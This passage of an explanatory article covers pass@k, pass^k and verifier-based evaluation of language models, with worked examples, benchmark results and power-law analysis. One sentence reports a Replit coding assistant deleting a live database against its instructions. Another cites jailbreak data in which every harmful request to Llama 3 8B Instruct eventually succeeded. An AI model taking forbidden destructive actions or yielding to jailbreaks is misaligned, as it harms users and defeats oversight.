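# Pass@k and verifiers: comparing models that are allowed many attempts

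## What is pass@k, and what does a verifier do?

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers from a language model to the same problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Researchers use it mostly for programming, mathematics and formal proof, where a computer can often check an answer. With k = 1, the score is ordinary average accuracy. With a larger k, one correct answer among the k is enough, but finding it depends on the verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate answer.

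### Random answers and the success probability

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce a working program on one run and a broken one on the next.

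An attempt (or sample) is one complete answer that a model produces, and it can be long. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models real bug reports from software projects and counted a whole session of navigating and editing the code as a single attempt.

Temperature controls how randomly the model's next token is chosen. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before computing the probabilities (*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, 2025). A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, so the software nearly always picks it, while a high temperature spreads probability more evenly across tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model gives the same answer every time unless there is another source of randomness. Higher temperatures produce more varied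 answers but also more errors and, eventually, nonsense.

For a given model, prompt and set of sampling settings, each problem has a success probability, p, which is the chance that one attempt is correct. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how p changes with temperature for four models, typically with 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. At temperature 0 the model gives only one answer, which is either right or wrong, so p is either 1 or 0. As temperature increased, nearly all questions followed one of two patterns: p started at 1 and declined, or it started at 0, rose to a single peak and then declined. Randomness helps in the second case because the model's default answer is wrong, so only a different answer can be correct.

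So p depends on the model, the problem and the settings. Users do not always control those settings. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and some values return an error. On Amazon's cloud service, the earlier Claude Fable 5 accepts requests only if temperature is 1.0 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documentation.

### From one attempt to k attempts

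Pass@1 is the average of p over the problems in a test. For larger k it is easiest to count failures. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the average of this quantity over the problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way, and many papers call it coverage.

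If a problem has p = 0.1, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. A hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.997%. Each further attempt multiplies the probability that every attempt fails by 0.9, so for a single problem that probability falls exponentially with k, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out.

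If a model has a probability p = 0.1 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is about two in three. Orly and colleagues use this relationship to measure difficulty. They define a problem's hardness as the number of attempts that brings the chance of success to 1 − 1/e, about 63%. For p = 0.1, that number is roughly 9.5.

The problems in a test vary widely in difficulty, so averaging over them needs some care. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that p was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three small Python problems attempted by Codex, an early OpenAI model. The formula gives the following chances of at least one correct program. The bottom row treats the three problems as a tiny test.

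| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84.5% | over 99.9% |
| Decode text whose letters were rotated in groups of three | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Average (pass@k) | 35.8% | 63.1% | 79.8% |

The bottom row has to come from the rows above it. Anyone who puts the average p of 35.8% straight into the formula gets 98.8% for k = 10, far above the true 63.1%. The first problem hardly needs its extra attempts and cannot lend them to the third. Pass@1 alone therefore does not determine pass@k; the spread of p across problems matters as well. (In practice nobody knows p exactly, and evaluators estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples with a formula made for the purpose.)

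The best temperature also changes with k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 the highest pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so a hundred of them are more likely to include a correct answer, even if each attempt is less reliable. At temperature 0, extra attempts don't help because they all repeat the first.

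### Producing an answer and recognising it

If only one of a hundred programs is correct, they are of little use to someone who cannot tell which one it is. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the value of repeated sampling as depending on both coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Precision, as they use the term, is how often the correct attempts can be identified.

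Suppose first that a user can't check the answers and picks one of the k at random. Her pick is correct with probability p, however large k is. Her expected score over a whole test is therefore pass@1, the same as if she had paid for only one attempt per problem.

If she has a perfect verifier, one that accepts every correct answer and no incorrect one, she gets a solution whenever at least one of the k answers is correct. If none is, the verifier rejects them all, and she at least knows that she has no solution. Her success rate over the test is therefore pass@k. This is the only reason to read pass@k as a measure of usefulness, and it depends on the verifier. Weaker methods of selection usually score between pass@1 and pass@k, though a bad one can do worse than a random pick.

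Meir and colleagues give a small example of a verifier. The task is to write a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list lie within a given distance of each other. The model's program wrongly compares only neighbours in the list. The verifier runs four unit tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares its output with the known correct output. The program passes the first three. The fourth test uses the list 1, 5, 1.2 and a distance of 0.5. The program misses the pair 1 and 1.2, so the verifier rejects it. With only the first three tests, the verifier would have accepted the faulty program.

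Verifiers differ in how much their acceptance proves:

- A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if it follows from the stated definitions and axioms, although, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns, it cannot establish that the formal statement is the one its author intended.
- Unit tests establish that a program behaves correctly on the inputs somebody thought to try, and leave every other input open.
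- A judging model, a language model that reads candidate answers and grades them, can handle work that no test or proof checker covers, but its verdict is a prediction and may be wrong in either direction.

Software that has been checked by tests can also be checked by proof. In *Lean*, a talk on the system he designed, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

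### Where the metric came from

Scoring a system on several tries at a program goes back at least to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019). The system received pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, and had to turn it into working C++. In each trial, it could compile one candidate and run it on public test cases. At the end, it submitted a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. With up to 100 trials, the best method succeeded on 44.7% of the programs, compared with about 25% for the system's first-choice translation.

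Kulal and colleagues named their score "success rate at B", where B is the budget. Their basic search tried candidate programs in order of decreasing probability, and better versions used the compiler's error messages to decide what to try next. Because these trials were not independent draws, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not describe the search.

Two years later, Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, credited that work with the metric, called it pass@k, and applied it to independent samples from a language model. They wanted to replace scores that compare a program's text with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. In their data, wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. They created a new test, HumanEval, with 164 Python problems and an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. They wrote the problems by hand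 because their model, Codex, had been trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already included solutions to existing problem collections.

The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 70.2% (a table in the same paper lists 72.3%). GPT-3, OpenAI's general model of the time, solved none of the problems with one attempt.

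A second model, Codex-S, was trained further on correct standalone functions, and its results show how much the choice of verifier matters. It solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. Chen and colleagues then drew 100 attempts per problem and compared two ways of selecting one. The share solved rose to 44.5% when they chose the program with the highest mean log-probability, roughly the one whose tokens the model rated most likely on average, and to 77.5% when they chose a program that passed the unit tests.

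Both selection methods chose from the same candidates. For about 54 of the 164 problems, or a third, Codex-S generated a program that passed the tests, but the program with the highest average log-probability per token failed. Choosing by the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the average could do slightly worse than choosing at random.

The same unit tests selected the program and graded it, so the 77.5% is pass@100, the score a user would get with what Chen and colleagues call an "oracle" that knows the tests in advance. Someone who types a comment into an editor and waits for the code to complete has no such tests. Chen and colleagues studied the log-probability method for such users.

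These numbers are now out of date as measures of ability. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reported a HumanEval pass@10 of 97.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 83.9% for the paper's own open model, which has 8 billion parameters. The open model scored higher with ten attempts than the largest Codex model had with a hundred.

### Base models and post-training

Codex and Codex-S differed only in their training, and much of the later argument about pass@k concerns how training affects p. A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training.

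Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts paired with good answers, which raises the probability of those answers. Codex-S was trained this way.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples answers to a problem, a verifier checks them, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name for the last training stage of their Tülu 3 models, which gave correct answers a reward of 10 and incorrect ones 0.

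Developers often combine these methods. The Tülu 3 recipe starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model and applies fine-tuning on examples, then preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR.

The verifier thus has a second use: besides selecting among sampled answers for a user, it determines what the model learns during RLVR. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the expected reward over problems and the model's sampled answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer 0, the expected reward on a single problem is p, and its average over the training problems is pass@1. Lambert and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Apart from that penalty, RLVR in this form trains directly for average accuracy, and its objective does not depend on k.

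## When does average accuracy rank two models in the wrong order?

Average accuracy can mislead a user who has a verifier and can make many attempts, because the model with the lower average may have some chance of solving nearly every problem while the other model has no chance on many of them. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós et al., 2025) gives an example with two imaginary models that works for a test of any size. Model A's probability p of solving a problem in one attempt is 1 on half of the test and 0 on the other half. Model B has p = 0.1 on every problem.

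| Attempts per problem (k) | Model A, pass@k | Model B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 50% | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.5% |

Model A's score is the same for every k because it solves some problems on the first attempt and never solves the others. Model B's chance of failing every attempt at a problem is 0.9^k, which falls below one half between k = 6 and k = 7. The two pass@k curves meet at this value of k, called the crossover, and the ranking reverses.

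A is five times as accurate as B, but a user with a perfect verifier and 20 attempts per problem would solve far more of the test with B. She could solve even more by using both. One attempt from A and six from B solve A's half of the test and 47% of the other half, about 73% in all, while seven attempts from B alone solve 52%.

Average accuracy can misrank two models for multiple attempts even if they have the same knowledge. Suppose both narrow every problem to two candidate answers, and the more plausible one is correct on 60% of problems and the other on the remaining 40%. A model that always gives the more plausible answer scores 60% at every k. A model that picks between the two at random on each attempt scores 50% with one attempt, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. Always giving the best guess is therefore better with one attempt but worse with two or more. Chen, Raventós and colleagues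 developed this argument to explain why further training raised a model's pass@1 but lowered its score at large k.

### No reversal on a single problem

On any single problem, the model with the higher success probability p is ahead at every k. If Model A has the higher p, its failure probability 1 − p is lower than Model B's. Raising two non-negative numbers to the same power k keeps them in the same order, so A is also less likely to fail k times in a row and therefore more likely to succeed at least once.

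The same holds for a whole test if one model has the higher p on every problem, since an average of larger numbers is larger. The ranking can therefore reverse only if each model is better than the other on at least one problem. In the example, A is better on the half it always solves, and B is better on the other half, which A never solves.

Pass@1 and pass@k weigh those advantages differently. In pass@1, a gain of 0.01 in p counts the same on every problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect of a small gain on pass@k is proportional to k(1 − p)^(k−1), the slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 10, this weight is about 3.9 at p = 0.1 and about 0.00000001 at p = 0.9. When k is large, improving on problems that a model rarely solves therefore raises pass@k far more than improving on problems it already solves reliably.

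Two models' pass@k curves can cross more than once, so an evaluator cannot always recommend one model below a single crossover and the other above it. This happens, for example, on a test of three problems where Model X has success probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5, and Model Y has 0.1, 0.1 and 1.

| k | Model X, pass@k | Model Y, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 50.7% | 46.0% |
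| 7 | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| 8 | 69.0% | 71.3% |

Y leads with one attempt because it always solves one of the problems. X leads from two to seven attempts because a few tries are usually enough when p is 0.5. Y leads again from eight attempts on, because X already solves its two easy problems almost every time and has only a 0.01 chance per attempt on the remaining one.

As k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has a nonzero chance of solving on a single attempt. If one model can solve more of the problems than another, it will have the higher pass@k once k is large enough, even if its average accuracy is lower, though this may take far more attempts than anyone would pay for.

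### How far attempts can raise a score

Although pass@1 does not determine pass@k, it does limit it. Take k = 7. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 on a problem adds 52 percentage points to the chance of solving it. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.00001 points. The curve of 1 − (1 − p)^k against p rises steeply at first and then flattens, a shape that mathematicians call concave. For a concave function, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average of the function's values is never greater than its value at the average. Applied to pass@k, this gives

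pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k.

Pass@k equals the upper bound when p is the same on every problem. For k of 2 or more, any variation in p across problems puts pass@k below that bound. Barakat and colleagues also give pass@1 as a lower bound on pass@k. The two are equal when every p is either 0 or 1.

Models A and B are therefore the two extremes, since B gains as much from extra attempts as its average accuracy allows and A gains nothing. Putting the average p into the formula gave too high a score for the three Codex problems because it computes the upper limit.

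Sometimes the bound rules out a reversal. A model with a pass@1 of 10% can reach at most 47% with six attempts, so no such model could overtake A before the seventh attempt, which is when B does. When two averages are close, the bound rules out very little. A model with a pass@1 of 80% could reach 96% with two attempts, while another with a pass@1 of 90% might still be at 90%.

A third imaginary model, C, has p = 0.5 on every problem, so its average accuracy is 50%, the same as A's. With seven attempts at each problem, C solves 99% of the test, while A still solves half. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize accuracy scores for agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) because accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random just as often.

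They propose a separate measure of consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, with p estimated from repeated runs. Model A gets the maximum of 1 and Model C gets 0. Model B gets 0.64, because it fails quite dependably. (A model that failed every time would also get 1, so the measure has to be read alongside accuracy.)

### Comparing models at equal cost

Comparing two models at the same k is fair only if their attempts cost the same, and often they don't. Giving both models the same budget is better. If each attempt costs a and each check costs c, a budget of S pays for S/(a + c) checked attempts, rounded down.

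Suppose an attempt by Model C costs 10 cents and an attempt by Model B costs 1 cent. C has p = 0.5 on every problem and B has p = 0.1, so C has the higher pass@k at every k. If both models have the same total budget for attempts and checks, which one solves more problems depends on how much each check costs.

| Spending per problem | Cost of one check | Model C | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | free | 2 attempts, 75% | 20 attempts, 88% |
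| 22 cents | 1 cent | 2 attempts, 75% | 11 attempts, 69% |

With free checks, the weaker model wins on every problem, which could never happen at equal k. But a check costs the same whichever model wrote the answer, so it raises the cheap model's cost per attempt by a much larger proportion. At 1 cent per check, a checked attempt costs 11 cents for C and 2 cents for B, and B's price advantage shrinks from a factor of 10 to 5.5. Ignoring the rounding, the two models break even when a check costs about 0.6 cents. If a human expert does the checking, the price of the attempts hardly matters, and the model with the higher p is the better buy.

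These figures assume that the user pays for all the attempts in advance. If she runs them one at a time and stops at the first answer that a perfect verifier accepts, she needs 1/p attempts on average, as long as she never gives up. A solution then costs (a + c)/p on average. With 1-cent checks, that is 22 cents from C and 20 cents from B, so B is now cheaper. B is slower, though, because it needs ten attempts in a row on average, compared with two for C.

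Some public rankings show cost next to the score. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which covers a series of AI reasoning tests, plots each system's performance against its cost per task, so readers can at least see when a higher score comes from higher spending.

### When every attempt must succeed

The right metric depends on whether the user can check many attempts (pass@k) or takes a single unchecked answer (pass@1). Barakat and colleagues say pass@1 still matters for many deployed systems because time and cost are limited, some problems have no reliable verifier, and the system needs a dependable single answer to fall back on.

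A user may also need every attempt to succeed. A shop whose agent handles the same kind of refund thousands of times gets no benefit from one success in eight. It also cannot always discard a failed attempt, because an agent's mistakes may have effects outside the conversation that another attempt would not undo. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this.

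The score for this use is pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a problem succeed, averaged over the problems. If the attempts are independent, it is the average of p^k. A model with p = 0.9 on every problem has a pass@8 of 99.999999% and a pass^8 of 43%.

A similar calculation applies to a task with many different steps, where one error spoils the result. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on a single try can still fail most multi-step tasks. If each step is 97% accurate and errors are independent, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 23 steps.

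The spread of p has the opposite effect on pass^k. Because p^k curves upwards, Jensen's inequality now implies that pass^k is at least (pass@1)^k, with equality when the model has the same p on every problem. Models A and C have the same average accuracy, but each is far better than the other at one of the two tasks.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (p is 1 or 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
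| Model C (p is 0.5 everywhere) | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

C is the better choice for finding solutions to hard problems, while A is better for dependable service, once the user knows which half of the work to give it.

### τ-bench

The name pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the company Sierra's test of customer-service agents. An agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model and uses software tools to look up and change records in a database, while following a written policy. The original test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

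In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's policy lets a customer return items from a delivered order or exchange them, but not both. The customer has hidden instructions to ask how much each option would save and choose the one that saves more. The agent succeeds only if it processes the return of the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, in its messages.

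The designers wrote each task to have exactly one correct final state, so a program can grade the result by comparing databases. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

Repeated trials of a task start from the same instructions and database. The conversations differ because the agent's and the customer's messages are both sampled randomly, so p here reflects variation in both. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, succeeded in about 61% of single trials in the retail part, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

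That drop is large, but it would be much larger if all the tasks were equally hard. With p = 0.61 on every task, pass^8 would be 0.61^8, or about 2%. GPT-4o must have succeeded reliably on a fair number of tasks and inconsistently or almost never on others.

The 2024 scores are now out of date. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists two successors of τ-bench, τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, under "Legacy Evaluations". But the pass^k metric is still in use. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, reports it on τ-bench and on an extension with more varied customers.

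### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google applied the same idea to very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@1 and pass@k on ever harder tasks measure the limit of a model's ability and hide how often it fails at simple tasks. Their test has 544 prompts across 20 categories of basic skill. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

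The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Under the main score, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The evaluators drew six answers per prompt and did not let the models search the web or run code.

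Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, the corresponding score for succeeding at least once. Their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 points for the least reliable.

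The at-least-once score is nearly useless for choosing between these models. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass@4 varied only from 98.5% to 100%, while family pass^4 varied from 18.6% to 92.4%. Nearly every model answers easy questions correctly at least once in four attempts, so only the stricter pass^4 score separates them.

Faisal reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a pass@1 of 97.8% and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. If it had the same 97.8% chance on every prompt, with independent attempts, it would get 16 out of 16 in about 70% of families. Its actual score is much higher, so its errors must cluster in a few families. This helps users, who can learn to avoid a consistent weakness. Visual perception is the obvious candidate because it accounts for 73% of the wrong answers across the models, mostly misjudged positions and directions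 or miscounted objects.

The authors kept a seed question only if at least one of five slightly older models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure rates therefore describe questions chosen because a model had failed them, and everyday questions should produce fewer failures. People also get some of the questions wrong. Faisal gives the human raters' average accuracy on a single attempt as 90.8%, which is below the pass@1 of the five leading models.

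## How much do many attempts gain when answers can be checked?

When a computer can check the answers, a weak model given many attempts can outperform a much stronger one. But further gains take more and more attempts, because most of the unsolved problems are ones where the model's success probability p is very low.

### Five tests, up to 10,000 attempts

AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, kept improving with up to a million samples per problem. Brown and colleagues later measured the effect of repeated sampling systematically, using five tests, in 2024.

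| Test | Task | Check | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | Known final answer | 10,000 |
| MATH | Harder word problems | Known final answer | 10,000 |
| MiniF2F-MATH | Formal proofs in Lean | Proof checker | 10,000 |
| CodeContests | Programming contests | Input-output tests | 10,000 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Bug reports from real software | The project's unit tests | 250 |

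Two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, attempted the first four tests. The bug reports needed more text than these models could take in, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, attempted them instead.

With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o beat all three models on every test they took. With more attempts, all three overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt score. On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That system had only one attempt per issue, so the result doesn't mean that DeepSeek's model was better.

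Some of the steepest gains came from very small models. Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, solved 0.02% of CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold increase. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia training data contained too little code.

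Only the last three tests come with an automatic check that a user could run. On GSM8K and MATH, coverage is the score of someone who already has the answer key, and the voting and scoring methods that Brown and colleagues tried there fell far short of it. (Some of the software tests were faulty too, though leaving out the affected bug reports changed the SWE-bench Lite results little.)

The scores are long out of date. On SWE-bench Verified, a related set of bug reports, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 89.6% in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

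### What the extra attempts cost

Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, with all the models using the same agent software.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Price per attempt | Issues solved | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved more of the 300 issues than one attempt with either GPT-4o or Claude, for less than a third of the money. The average cost per solved issue was about 12 cents with DeepSeek's model, 54 cents with GPT-4o and 64 cents with Claude.

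These prices don't include the cost of running the project's tests to check each attempt. If each run cost a little over 3 cents, five checked attempts by DeepSeek's model would cost as much as one by Claude.

Which model does better with a fixed amount of computation depends on the task. Brown and colleagues compared the two Llama models when both used the same number of arithmetic operations to produce answers. The 8-billion-parameter model had higher coverage at every amount of computation on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the 70-billion-parameter model was nearly always ahead on CodeContests. The larger model needs roughly nine times as much computation per token, so on hard problems, where p is small for both models, it does better at equal computation only if its p is more than about nine times the smaller model's (assuming answers of similar length).

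### The power law

Most of the coverage curves in the study roughly follow the formula

log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b,

where a and b are negative constants, fitted separately for each model and test. At k = 1 the right-hand side is simply a, so a is the logarithm of pass@1. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards 0 and coverage rises towards 100%. A relationship like this, in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another, is a power law.

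Fitting the formula to the two SWE-bench Lite scores, 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250, gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21 with natural logarithms. The fitted curve predicts 27% at five attempts, fairly close to the measured 29.6%. It also predicts that reaching 80% would take about 24,000 attempts per issue, or about $170 per issue at DeepSeek's price. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it gives a sense of how quickly the cost grows.

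Brown and colleagues say their formula is less exact than the laws that relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it. The fit is worst on MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for the smaller Llama model clearly departs from the formula. The formula always approaches 100% with more attempts, so it must eventually fail if a model has no chance of solving some of the problems.

Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of k and found that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. Small and large models in a family therefore need roughly the same multiple of attempts to go from, for example, 20% to 40% coverage, although the small model needs more attempts to reach 20%.

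### Why averaging produces a power law

A power law is surprising here, because the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with k, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed both patterns for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over the problems followed a power law.

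The explanation is that p varies so much between problems. Suppose p follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1),

where α and β are positive constants. With a small α, many problems have a p close to 0.

To get the share of the whole test that is still unsolved after k attempts, multiply the failure probability (1 − p)^k by the density and integrate over p. The extra factor only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integral has the same form as before:

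unsolved share = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

Here B(α, β) is the integral of p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) from 0 to 1. It equals Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. Substituting this gives

unsolved share = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)].

The first bracket does not depend on k. The second approaches k^(−α) as k grows, because adding α to the argument of a gamma function multiplies its value by roughly the argument to the power α. The unsolved share therefore falls in proportion to k^(−α). When coverage is close to 100%, its logarithm is nearly minus the unsolved share, so this is Brown and colleagues' formula with b = −α.

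For example, a model whose p follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5 has an average p of 0.1. The imaginary Model B has the same average, but its p was 0.1 on every problem. The table gives the share of problems that each model leaves unsolved.

| Attempts (k) | p = 0.1 on every problem | p varies (α = 0.5, β = 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
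| 1,000 | practically 0 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 2.1% |

Once k is large, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. That factor is 4 in this example and would be 32 if α were 0.2.

The power of k can be explained more simply. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k, and probably hasn't solved those whose p is well below it. So the unsolved share is roughly proportional to the share of problems with p below 1/k. For small p, the Beta distribution makes that share proportional to (1/k)^α, which is k^(−α).

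The power law doesn't require p to follow a Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that a power law with exponent −α appears for large k if and only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(α−1). The rest of the distribution affects only the early part of the curve. Because the theorem concerns large k, it doesn't explain why the formula also fits reasonably well at low coverage.

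They found an exception in data on jailbreaking, in which an attacker repeatedly tries to make a model comply with a harmful request. For most models, the average success of the attacks followed a power law in the number of attempts. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it rose faster than any power law because all 159 requests succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly hopeless requests to slow the rise.

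The theory also helps with forecasting. An evaluator can fit a distribution to the values of p and calculate the coverage curve from it, instead of extending a measured curve. In tests on synthetic data with a known exponent, this method cut the relative error of the estimated exponent to about a tenth.

### Formal proof

Formal proof suits repeated sampling best, because Lean can reject thousands of failed proofs without a mathematician reading any of them. Many prover results are reported with the number of attempts, so the diminishing returns are easy to see. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists scores for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs, on MiniF2F's 244 test problems from school-level competitions. The model solved 84.6% with 32 attempts per problem, 87.9% with 1,024 and 90.2% with 8,192.

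Making 256 times as many attempts solved about 14 more problems. The unsolved share fell from 15.4% to 9.8%, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about −0.08. At that rate, halving the unsolved share would take roughly 5,000 times as many attempts.

The results are different on harder tests. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores on FATE, a collection of problems in abstract and commutative algebra at three levels of difficulty.

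| Prover | FATE-M, 1 → 64 attempts | FATE-H, 1 → 64 attempts | FATE-X, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 25.3% → 62.7% | 0.4% → 3.0% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 21.2% → 48.7% | 0.4% → 2.0% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 10.5% → 36.0% | 0.5% → 2.0% | 0% |

On the easiest level, 64 attempts more than doubled every score. On the middle level, FATE-H, scores rose by a larger factor but stayed at 3% or less, and on the hardest level no model solved any problem in 64 attempts. If DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had the same 0.4% chance per attempt of solving each FATE-H problem, it would have solved about 23% of them with 64 attempts. It solved only 3%, so its chance of success must have been almost entirely concentrated in a few problems.

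PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, was a hard test until recently. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 7.1% of it with 1,024 attempts. Hilbert, a system that breaks a theorem into smaller claims and proves them separately, solved 70.0% with 1,840 attempts. By 30 September 2026, several systems had reportedly solved all 672 problems (*Numina Fuse*, 2026).

Those perfect scores are not pass@k results for any particular k. *Compile to Compress* (2026) cautions that the computing budgets of the large closed systems are not standardized. Most of the newer systems are also agents, which test parts of a proof, read the error messages and try again, so "one attempt" can include a great many failed proofs. One of these agents, described in *MerLean-Prover* (2026), runs on the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7 and proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

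### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that every attempt starts afresh. Brown and colleagues kept their attempts isolated in this way and left learning from earlier attempts to future work. If an agent can read why its last proof failed, its chance of success changes from one try to the next. The probability that k tries all fail is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ),

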